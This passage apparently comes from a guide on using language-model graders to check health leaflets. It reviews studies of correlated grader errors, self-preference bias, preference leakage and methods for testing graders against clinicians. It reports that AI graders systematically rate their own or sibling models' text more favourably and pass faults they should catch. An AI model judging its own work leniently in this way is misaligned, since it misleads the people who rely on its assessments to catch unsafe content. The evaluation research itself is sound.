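Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and Kohli deliberately included ones on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. People also make correlated errors, though fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

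*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) reports a higher figure with weaker graders. The study used five small models with downloadable weights, each given two styles of instruction, to make ten graders. The graders picked the better answer in each of 1,133 pairs. Their average correlation was 0.21, and the ten together were worth 3.51 independent graders.

They then tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three much stronger models from different companies. On 400 pairs from the same test set, the models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent models. On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of answers, they averaged 71% accuracy and were equivalent to 1.37 independent models.

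| Panel | Graders | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |

A panel with a higher effective number is not necessarily more accurate. The small models averaged only 63% accuracy on the 400 pairs, and their errors were more independent partly because they made so many. The three leading models reached 93.3% by majority vote, while the mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%, even though its effective number was far higher. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority will be. It is best read alongside the graders' accuracy, as a correction to the impression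 that "ten out of ten approved" gives.

Related graders can also outvote the ones that are right. In the small-model panel, the majority was wrong on 319 pairs, and removing one cluster of graders with correlated errors corrected 104 of those verdicts. In the study on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A service that only counts votes ignores a lone objection, which in that study was often correct. It could instead have a person look up the fact whenever any grader objects.

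### Graders from the same family and from different families

If shared training causes shared errors, graders from different companies should have fewer of them in common. The evidence for this is mixed.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan give the clearest support in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (ICML 2026). They compared ten models on three tasks: judging whether a search result was relevant, a comment was toxic, or a summary was good. For each pair of models, they estimated a "coupling", which measures how strongly the two models' verdicts go together beyond what the right answer explains. A coupling of 0 means there is no such link. The scale differs from that of a correlation, and couplings can only be meaningfully compared within a task.

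| Measurement | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, toxicity (coupling) | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, relevance (coupling) | 0.40 to 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, summaries (coupling) | 0.10 to 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (correlation) | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models (correlation) | 0.40 | 0.42 |

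The team concludes that couplings within a family consistently exceed those across families, and eight of their nine comparisons support this. The exception is the pair of DeepSeek models, which were slightly less coupled on summaries than models from different families. For Anthropic's models on summaries, the coupling was almost three times the cross-family average.

In Kohli's panel, the family effect was small, and the three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Kim and colleagues' data, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of matching wrong answers on HuggingFace and 2.2 points on Helm. Hossain and colleagues had predicted more correlation within families and found it in one dataset but the reverse in another.

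Using a grader from another family is therefore a modest improvement on average, and how much it helps depends on the task. A service that replaces a grader from the same family with another company's model can't assume that φ has fallen much, let alone to 0.

Researchers also disagree about how far better vote counting can help. The established methods that Kohli tested recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Balasubramanian and colleagues used a method that estimates which graders tend to vote alike and discounts their agreement. It raised accuracy from 69% to 79% on toxicity and from 74% to about 80% on summaries, which still left about one summary in five misjudged. No such method can catch an error that every grader passes, because the votes contain no sign of it.

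### An earlier case in software

Engineers met the same problem decades ago, when they hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by majority vote. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The researchers then ran every version on a million test inputs.

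Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the common faults analysed all appeared at both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at the chosen point is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier use had cleared of ambiguities. They offered several possible explanations without settling on one. Compilers and testing may remove the unique faults and leave the common ones, or some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people working separately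 make mistakes in the same places.

The experiment is a reason not to blame every shared error on shared training data. The exception to the rule about stopping lithium is also easy to forget, so two models with entirely separate training might both leave it out.

The experiment covered one small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that the reliability of multiple versions may be lower than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. The result was controversial, and they later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. At NASA, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence for software with extremely low failure rates. A leaflet service is in a better position because its error rates are high enough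 to measure.

### How far the figures apply to health leaflets

Most of these measurements come from exam questions, sentence pairs and preferences between chatbot answers. The few from medicine show results in the same direction, but none of them measures how often two graders miss the same fault in a leaflet.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested committees of three models on clinical questions. In twelve comparisons, the committee was more accurate than its best member three times, and never by more than 0.6 percentage points. It made fewer high-risk errors in one comparison and more in seven. However, these committees answered by vote, and a service that lets any single grader block a leaflet would catch more errors than a majority vote.

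*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) used a task closer to a yes/no rubric. It paired medical exam questions with proposed answers, half of them wrong, and had models judge whether each answer was correct. The most common outcome was that every model was right, and cases where nearly all of them were wrong were rare. This is more encouraging than the multiple-choice results, but no voting rule can correct those rare cases.

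Rubric grading has similar problems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), whose tests include HealthBench, compared language models with a cheaper grader called a decision model. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors. The paper suggests several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading, unwritten conventions in the rubric and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot show which are responsible. The cause matters because a clinic could fix an unclear rubric line in an afternoon, but would need a source outside the models to correct a false belief they share.

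Some shared "errors" may also be faults in the answer key. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical benchmarks, manually inspected the questions that all twelve got wrong and on which at least eight chose the same answer. A service could likewise inspect the leaflets that its clinicians had approved but its graders all reject.

The figures for real leaflets could be lower or higher than those above. Lithium is an old and well-documented drug, so the models may share few errors about it, and a grader given the HSE booklet relies less on its own knowledge. But supplying a source will not remove every shared error. Kohli's nine models were given all the text they needed and still misread the same sentences. If a test interval has recently changed and nobody supplies the new one, nearly every grader could make the same mistake.

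Until a service has measured its own miss rate, it can at least run the calculation under more than one assumption. In the example of 1,000 leaflets, 16 errors pass the check if the grader shares none of the writer's false beliefs, and 48 pass if shared false beliefs account for half the errors. A plan that is acceptable only at the lower figure depends on an assumption that nobody has checked.

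## Choosing the model that grades

The clinic could have its lithium leaflet graded by the writer model itself, a sibling model, a model from another family, or a panel of several models. The choice affects how many factual errors the grader shares with the writer. It also affects self-preference, which can lead the grader to pass a fault even when it has the facts to catch it.

Grading is cheap enough that price need not determine which model to use. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 for two leading models to score 2,000 short answers on five qualities, or about 4 cents per answer. They estimated that human raters would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Even if grading a leaflet with a long rubric cost 20 times as much as grading a short answer, two models could check 300 leaflets for about $230. Staff time costs more,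 because a second supplier means another contract and someone has to retest the grader whenever either company replaces its model.

### Is the writer's text simply better?

A model may prefer its own text because that text is the best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that many studies could not rule this out because they compared the scores a grader gave its own text with the scores it gave other models' texts. On that measure, a model that wrote better text would appear biased even if it graded fairly.

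Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, showed how misleading the simple measure of bias can be. They had graders from four model families choose between answers from the same four families. By that measure, the Qwen grader favoured its own family by 16 percentage points and the Yi grader showed no bias. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. When the team compared how different graders treated the same family's answers, both graders had a bias of 7.6 points.

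The remedy is to hold the text fixed and change the grader. All the graders then read the same words, so the quality of the text cannot explain a difference between their verdicts. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this for medical answers with a measure called Answer Rank Bias:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the outside graders − rank from the text's own grader

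In a hypothetical test, eight models each write a lithium leaflet and then rank all eight leaflets from 1 (best) to 8. One model ranks its own leaflet 2nd, while the other seven rank it 3.5 on average. The bias is 3.5 − 2 = +1.5 places. If the leaflet were simply excellent, all eight models would rank it near the top and the bias would be close to 0.

A weaker form of the objection remains, because the writer's own grader could be right about a merit that the other seven miss. Only a judgement from outside the group of models can settle that. Awuni and colleagues had two people label some of their pairs, and adjusting for those labels did not reduce the family bias. But the two agreed on only two-thirds of those pairs, so this check could have missed small differences in quality.

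### Eight models grading medical answers

Ansari and colleagues tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a clinical search service. Each model then scored the eight answers to every question on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness, and ranked them. The graders did not see which model had written each answer, and the answers were in random order.

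Every grader favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other graders did, out of a possible seven. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the paper's win rates and average ranks.

| Model | Average place from its own grader | Average place from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 |
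| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The Qwen models are good evidence that the bias doesn't just reflect the quality of the answers. Their answers were the weakest of the eight, and the Qwen graders also ranked them near the bottom, but a little higher than the other graders did. However, the table is a poor guide to which grader is fairest. The other graders ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its bias could hardly have exceeded one place, and it came very close to that.

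A model can also seem to favor its own answers by rank but not by score. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other graders did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Terra probably grades strictly overall, but less strictly when the text is its own. A clinic that used it with a fixed pass mark might see only that it is strict, and not that it is more lenient with its own text.

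The bias changed little in three further checks. It was +1.26 on a sample of 100 questions when the graders worked without the five criteria. On another 200 questions, the team told the graders who had written each answer, and the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. The medical specialty made no clear difference.

The team also had each model play the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a model from a fifth developer, Mistral, as the patient. The bias was smaller in these consultations, between +0.53 and +0.62 depending on how much of the conversation the graders saw, with no clear trend as the conversation grew longer.

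Physicians had not finished their blinded review of the answers when the paper appeared, so the results show that graders disagree about their own text in a consistent direction, but not how often this leads to a clinical error. Each model also wrote and graded only once per question. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, and the team maintains a public leaderboard for later ones.

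### Siblings

Using a sibling of the writer model as the grader may remove very little of this bias. When Ansari and colleagues grouped the two models of each family, the bias was +1.27, about the same as for a model's own answers. The group includes the grader that wrote the answer, so they say that they cannot tell from this figure whether the sibling shares the preference. But if both graders count equally, an unbiased sibling would have lowered the average to about 0.6, so the published figures imply that siblings favoured the answers by a little over one place.

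Awuni and colleagues provide more direct evidence, using graders that never assessed their own text. Graders from all four families still favoured other models in their family, by 3.4 points for Llama and up to 8.4 for Gemma. *Play Favorites* (2025) likewise found that GPT and Claude graders gave higher scores to other models in their families.

### Which graders are biased

Self-preference is common but not universal. *UDA* (2025) reports values from −38% to +90% on one set of questions. A negative value means that a model underrates its own answers.

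Yang and colleagues used pairs of answers that two separate models had scored as practically equal, and showed each pair to the grader in both orders. They counted how often the grader chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer both times when other models had written the pair. Of 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no significant preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against 42%.

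More capable models were not reliably fairer. Six of the 20 models could easily tell a good answer from a bad one but still favoured themselves when the answers were equal. A result for one version of a model also may not hold for the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked itself down in this study, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, favoured itself in Ansari and colleagues' study, although the two studies used different methods.

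### Self-preference with yes/no criteria

Ranking eight answers is unlike checking one leaflet against a list. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models on yes/no criteria, with a ratio of two miss rates:

ratio = share of failed criteria that the grader passes in its own text ÷ share that it passes in unrelated models' texts

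A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a grader wrongly passes 15% of the criteria that its own leaflets fail and 10% of the criteria that other models' leaflets fail, its ratio is 1.5.

The first experiments used criteria that a computer can check, so the right answer was certain. In one, graders read code and predicted whether it would pass a given test. GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass for 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, but for only 2% of those that unrelated models' code had failed, a ratio of 20. A stronger model's coding mistakes may be harder to spot, which would raise the ratio even without bias. But when Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, the ratio was still about 5.

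On simple writing instructions, such as using no commas, eleven of the twelve graders had ratios above 1, but most were so close to 1 that chance could explain them. The ratio of 20 came from one model judging code, so applying it to leaflets would be a mistake.

HealthBench is much closer to a leaflet. No computer program can check its criteria, so the team took the majority verdict of five models from different families as the right answer. GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of the criteria that its own replies failed and 5.4% of those that unrelated models' replies failed, a ratio of 1.54. This raised its own total by 4 to 5 points out of 100, after allowing for its general leniency. The smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11 extra points. The two Llama graders had ratios of 0.71 and 0.80 and the two Claude graders 0.90 and 0.93, so none of these four favoured itself.

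The majority verdict probably hides some of the bias, because one of the five votes came from GPT-oss-120B, a model in GPT-5's family. Without that vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67.

### The criteria most affected

Self-preference was stronger on some kinds of HealthBench criteria than on others. Pombal and colleagues estimated how much each kind increased the odds that a grader would wrongly pass its own text. Criteria about emergency referral roughly doubled the odds, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.9 times. Criteria under the communication theme raised them about 6.5 times, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1.1 to 38. Criteria about things a text must not do raised them by only about 8%.

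The paper does not test why. Criteria on communication and emergency referral leave a lot to interpretation. Where official sources differ, as they do on lithium toxicity, "Is the emergency advice appropriate?" has no single answer, and a grader may favour phrasing close to its own. A criterion about forbidden content, such as "Does the leaflet tell readers to change their own dose?", depends instead on the grader finding the fault. If it overlooks the sentence, the leaflet passes.

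More precise wording should help with the first problem. A criterion such as "Does the leaflet tell readers with slurred speech to stop taking lithium and call 999 or go to A&E?" leaves much less to interpret. Precise wording will not remove self-preference completely, since the bias also appeared where a computer could check every criterion.

### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed that graders recognise their own text, that they favour familiar text, and that they reward length.

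The first explanation is that models may prefer their own writing partly because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to pick out their own summaries of news articles, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. When the team trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries rose as recognition improved. Results from training on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fitted the same relationship between recognition and preference. These findings suggest that recognition contributes to the preference, although the team accepts that a correlation cannot prove it.

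*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposed familiarity as the cause of the bias instead. It measured familiarity by perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model. Models gave low-perplexity text higher scores than human raters did, whether or not the models had written it. On this account, a model favours its own text because that text is the most predictable to it.

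Later results give some support to both explanations. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a grader's own family was about twice as predictable to the grader, word by word, as other text. Controlling for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, though another shared cause could produce the same pattern. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference in code even among the texts most predictable to the grader, so familiarity is not the whole explanation. In their data, graders were lenient with their own code when they correctly identified it as theirs (a ratio of 1.88) and strict when they did not (0.72). On HealthBench, the corresponding ratios were 1.01 and 0.78.

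Under either explanation, removing the author's name from a leaflet leaves its style unchanged. Removing the name did not reduce the bias in Ansari and colleagues' study.

Length has a strong effect of its own. In the same study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher and scored 0.59 points more out of 5. In the consultations, doubling the length raised the rank by between 1.7 and 3 places. The team also cites an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even under unrelated questions. But length doesn't explain self-preference, because every grader reads the same text. Graders also showed less bias towards their own longer answers to the physicians' questions, and more towards their own longer consultations.

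Some of the reward for length is fair, since a longer leaflet has room for more warnings. But the clinic asked for two pages, and a grader that favors long text will keep approving additions. A word count can enforce the limit without a language model.

### Writers trained on a grader's output

Models from different companies can still share habits, because developers often train a student model on text written by a stronger teacher model, and the student picks up some of the teacher's habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the teacher later grades the student. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, trained a copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers, and had graders choose between the two students.

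| Relation between the grader and the model that wrote the training text | How far the student's win rate rose above the two graders' average |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Indirect, through an intermediate student | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Sibling from the same series | 8.9% |
| Sibling from an older series | 2.8% |

The effect did not appear in every pairing, and it was close to zero between students of GPT-4o and of Llama 3.3. Where it did appear, the graders could not have explained it, because they identified their students' text no better than chance. A small program trained to do so identified it 82% of the time, so the text contained recognisable traces.

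The experiment covers writers that learned from the grader. A grader that learned from the writer might well be biased too, as Li, Sun and colleagues expect, but they did not test this. This matters most to organisations that use a small in-house model, which may have learned from a leading company's model. They should ask the supplier what text the model was trained on before treating a grader as unrelated, though developers often do not disclose it.

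### Reducing self-preference

Changing the grader's prompt or having it reason more does little to reduce its bias towards related models. Li, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly judged in favour of a related student model more often than it wrongly judged against it. The gap was 17.8 points with the original prompt, 18.3 with a changed prompt and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. Yang and colleagues found that asking the grader to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce it.

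Calibration worked better, reducing the gap to 7.3 points. The team used a separate set of examples to estimate the grader's bias and then adjusted its verdicts. A clinic would need texts with known right answers to do this, and would have to repeat it for every new model version.

Rewriting the text before grading gave mixed results. In one experiment, a third model removed the writer's style but kept the meaning, and the bias between students of GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In another, paraphrasing did not help. Rewriting safety instructions before grading is also risky, because the grader would be approving sentences that readers never see.

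A grader choosing between two drafts can compare them on one quality at a time. Yang and colleagues asked separately which answer was more relevant, accurate, deep, logical and clear, then chose the answer that won on most of the five. This reduced the bias of four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average. The clinic should also show the grader each pair in both orders. In Awuni and colleagues' study, swapping the two answers changed 55% of the choices, a larger problem than family preference.

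Using a panel of models reduces self-preference but does not eliminate it. On code written by GPT-5, a majority vote of five models, including GPT-5, reduced the ratio from 20 to 4.2. The panel's makeup also affects the results. Awuni and colleagues found that when one panel member came from the same family as the model that wrote one of the two texts, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced between families.

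Pombal and colleagues could also reduce the bias by dropping the criteria on which graders disagreed most. That is reasonable when ranking models, but for a lithium leaflet the disputed criterion may be the one about when to call an ambulance. The clinic should rewrite that criterion or have a person decide whether the leaflet meets it.

### Which grader suits which job

| Grader | Added cost | What it can remove | What it leaves |
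|---|---|---|---|
| The writer model | A second request to the same model | Slips, contradictions, missing headings | Its own false beliefs and all of its self-preference |
| A sibling | Little, with the same supplier | Slips, and possibly some self-preference | Most shared beliefs and much of the family preference |
| A model from another family | A second supplier and its own tests | Most direct self-preference and some shared errors | Common errors, the liking for length, hidden relatedness |
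| A panel without the writer's family | Several times the price, and more sound leaflets to reread | The same, plus some faults of single graders | Errors that all its members share |

The writer model is good enough for tidying an early draft, where a later check can catch any faults it misses. It should not give final approval to anything with safety-critical statements.

For the lithium leaflet, the best starting point is one strong model from another family, given precise criteria and the official booklet to check against. A weak grader from another family could easily be worse than a strong one from the same family as the writer, because it would miss more faults of every kind. Low self-preference does not show how closely the chosen grader agrees with clinicians.

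A panel of graders is most useful for choosing between writer models or competing drafts, where a bias that shifts the ranking by one or two places can decide the winner. No grader on the panel should share a model family with some candidates but not others. For approving a single leaflet, a second grader from a third family is worth adding if an objection from either grader sends the leaflet to a person. Further graders add less, because even three leading models may be worth fewer than two independent graders.

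Some organisations can use only one supplier, for example because of a data contract, so they must grade with either the model that wrote the leaflet or a sibling. Going by Li, Sun and colleagues' figures, an older sibling may be less biased, but it will usually be a weaker grader. These organisations would do better to use the strongest sibling they have, supply the official source text with every request, and have clinicians read a larger share of the leaflets that pass.

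## Testing the grader against clinicians

A clinic that has picked a strong grader from another model family still has to measure how many faulty leaflets the grader would pass. To do this, it has to give the grader leaflets with faults that clinicians already know about and count how many it passes.

### Running the test

1. Draw drafts at random from the actual writer model, using the clinic's own brief and source documents. Error rates change with the instructions as well as the model, so someone else's collection of faulty texts is a poor substitute.
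2. Have two clinicians read each draft separately and mark every error, its type and how serious it is. They should not see the grader's verdict, because a reader who knows that a leaflet has passed may search it less carefully. They settle any disagreements before anyone looks at the grader's results.
3. Plant known errors in drafts that the clinicians found sound.
4. Run the grader exactly as it will run in the loop, with the same rubric, reference documents and pass mark.
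5. For each type of error, report how many faulty drafts the grader received and how many it passed. Count the sound drafts it rejected too, since a grader that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero.

Planted errors are necessary because serious faults are fairly rare. If 5% of drafts are faulty, clinicians would have to read about 1,200 to collect 60 faulty ones, and those 60 might include only one or two outdated test intervals.

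| Type of error | How to plant it in a sound lithium leaflet |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | Change the blood test interval on one page only |
| Advice beyond the text's role | Add a sentence on adjusting the dose at home |
| False statement | Replace paracetamol with ibuprofen throughout |
| Wrong threshold for urgent help | Move slurred speech from the emergency list to the list for the next appointment |
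| Invented detail | Change the helpline number to another in the same format |
| Outdated guidance | Restore an interval from an earlier edition of the official guidance, on every page |
| Omission | Delete the painkiller warning and its heading |

Each altered leaflet should contain exactly one error. If someone puts an outdated interval on page one but leaves the current one on page two, the contradiction is a second error, which the grader can catch without knowing which interval is right. The clinic should also run the grader on the unaltered version of each leaflet, and count a rejection as a catch only if the grader names the planted error. Otherwise a grader that rejected half of all leaflets at random would seem to catch half of the errors.

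Because people choose the planted errors, they may leave out the errors that the writer and grader models share, which the grader is most likely to miss. The clinic should therefore report natural and planted errors separately. It can also copy the natural errors that its clinicians find into other leaflets, which makes the planted set more like the writer model's real mistakes.

The results also need to stay separate by error type. A grader might catch all 60 contradictions but miss 40 of 60 omissions. The combined miss rate of 33% would hide that the grader can't be trusted to catch omissions.

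### Why high agreement can mean nothing

Developers often report how often a grader agrees with clinicians. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 leaflets contain a serious error, and compare two graders:

| | Grader that passes everything | Grader that catches most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty leaflets passed, out of 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Sound leaflets rejected, out of 950 | 0 | 60 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 95% | 93% |
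| Miss rate | 100% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.50 |

The grader that passes everything has the higher agreement, because it is right about all 950 sound leaflets. It also misses every serious error.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this kind of easy agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If 95% of leaflets are sound and a grader passes every leaflet, chance alone would produce 95% agreement, so κ is 0.

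Kappa is a much better measure than raw agreement, but it can't replace the miss rate. A grader that passed 15 of the 50 faulty leaflets and rejected only 5 sound ones would have a κ of 0.77, which researchers conventionally call "substantial", despite missing 30% of the faulty leaflets.

### How little a small test proves

If a grader's true miss rate is *p*, its chance of catching all of *n* faulty leaflets is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

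upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If the grader catches all 60 faulty leaflets in a test, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 4.9%. A grader that misses one faulty leaflet in 20 would still catch all 60 in about one test in 20.

| Faulty leaflets in the test, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
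| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One miss in 60 raises the limit to 7.7%. The limit also has to be calculated separately for each type of error. Sixty errors spread over seven types gives eight or nine of each, and a grader that catches all nine planted omissions could still miss up to 28% of omissions in general. To get below 5% for every type, the clinic would need about 420 planted errors. That is feasible because deleting a warning takes a minute, and most of the clinicians' time goes into confirming that the original leaflets are sound.

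These limits assume that the test leaflets differ. Deleting the same sentence from 60 nearly identical leaflets is more like repeating one test 60 times than running 60 separate tests.

### Graders that passed known failures

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) is the published study closest to this procedure. The team had GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, diagnose 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively less information. Two doctors and two senior medical interns scored the answers on seven qualities, including the diagnosis, the reasoning about alternatives and clarity. The team then gave four graders 142 failures, which these experts had scored at 0.25 or less out of 1. Each grader received the case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as a pass.

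| Grader | Known failures passed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 138 of 138 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 126 of 142 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 80 of 141 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 | 47.9% |

The graders had access to the correct diagnosis, so not knowing it can't explain these misses. One patient had a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT's reasoning mentioned signs of this, but its final answer named a blockage in the first part of the intestine. The experts gave that answer 0, and the automated graders gave it full marks. A clinic that supplies the official booklet to its grader still has to test whether the grader uses it.

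GPT-4o-mini's rate of 47.9% also averages very different results. The model passed 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the failures in reasoning about alternatives.

Both models that graded their own answers scored them higher than the other graders did: 0.88 against 0.79 for HuatuoGPT, and 0.91 against 0.86 for GPT-4o-mini. This shows self-preference, but not how far any grader's scores were from the clinicians'. All four models are small, and rare diagnoses are harder to judge than a lithium leaflet, so the miss rates are a poor guide to how a leading model would perform in 2026.

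### Missed safety problems in mental health answers

Psychoeducation is more like answering questions about mental health than making diagnoses. For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to assess answers to 100 questions from a public counselling forum. Each question had four answers, from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a human therapist. Five professionals rated each answer, making 2,000 evaluations, and copied out any sentences they thought were incorrect, were harmful or gave medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. Nine AI graders, including GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then did the same task with the same criteria.

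Most graders gave higher scores than the professionals did. For factual accuracy, they often gave full or nearly full marks whatever the answer contained. All nine gave the lowest possible scores for harmful language, even where professionals had flagged some. The team also checked whether the graders had picked out the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. Most graders found none of the incorrect or harmful sentences, and some found a few of those containing unauthorised medical advice.

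Li, Yao and colleagues stress that the professionals rated Gemini lowest of the three models, while every grader ranked it above GPT-4. This finding is also weaker than it sounds, because the professionals scored the two models almost equally, with averages of 3.26 out of 5 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4.

In a follow-up, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions likely to provoke particular faults, such as recommending a specific drug or speculating about symptoms. Five other practitioners judged whether nine models' answers contained the fault each question targeted. Eight graders then answered the same yes/no question, given a definition and an example, and were right 63% to 74% of the time. Going by the published fault rates, about 26% of the answers contained the fault, so a program that always answered "no fault" would have been right about 74% of the time, as often as the most accurate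 grader.

That grader was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its accuracy was misleading. Six of the other seven graders had a higher F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of faults caught with the share of flagged faults that are real. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached only 0.50.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison called MentalAlign-70k. Three experts with psychiatric training rated ten replies in each of 1,000 conversations on seven qualities, for a total of 70,000 ratings. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same replies, and the team excluded cases where a grader rated its own text. The last column below shows how consistently each grader ranked the models in the same order as the experts, where 1 is perfect.

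| Quality | Graders' average minus experts' average, on a five-point scale | Consistency with the experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Informativeness | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Relevance | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.31 to 0.73 |
| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26 to 0.69 |

The graders inflated empathy scores most, but a clinic could correct for a consistent inflation by raising the pass mark. The graders' safety rankings differed from the experts', which a clinic could not correct. This may be partly because the experts found few unsafe replies. Their average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96 out of 5, which leaves little to rank. Data like this can't show whether a grader would notice a dangerous reply.

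The high figures in the table are also limited, because Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all the conversations before comparing the rankings. A consistency of 0.95 therefore means that a grader can identify which model gives better guidance overall. The clinic needs to know whether the grader can judge a single leaflet, which these averages don't measure.

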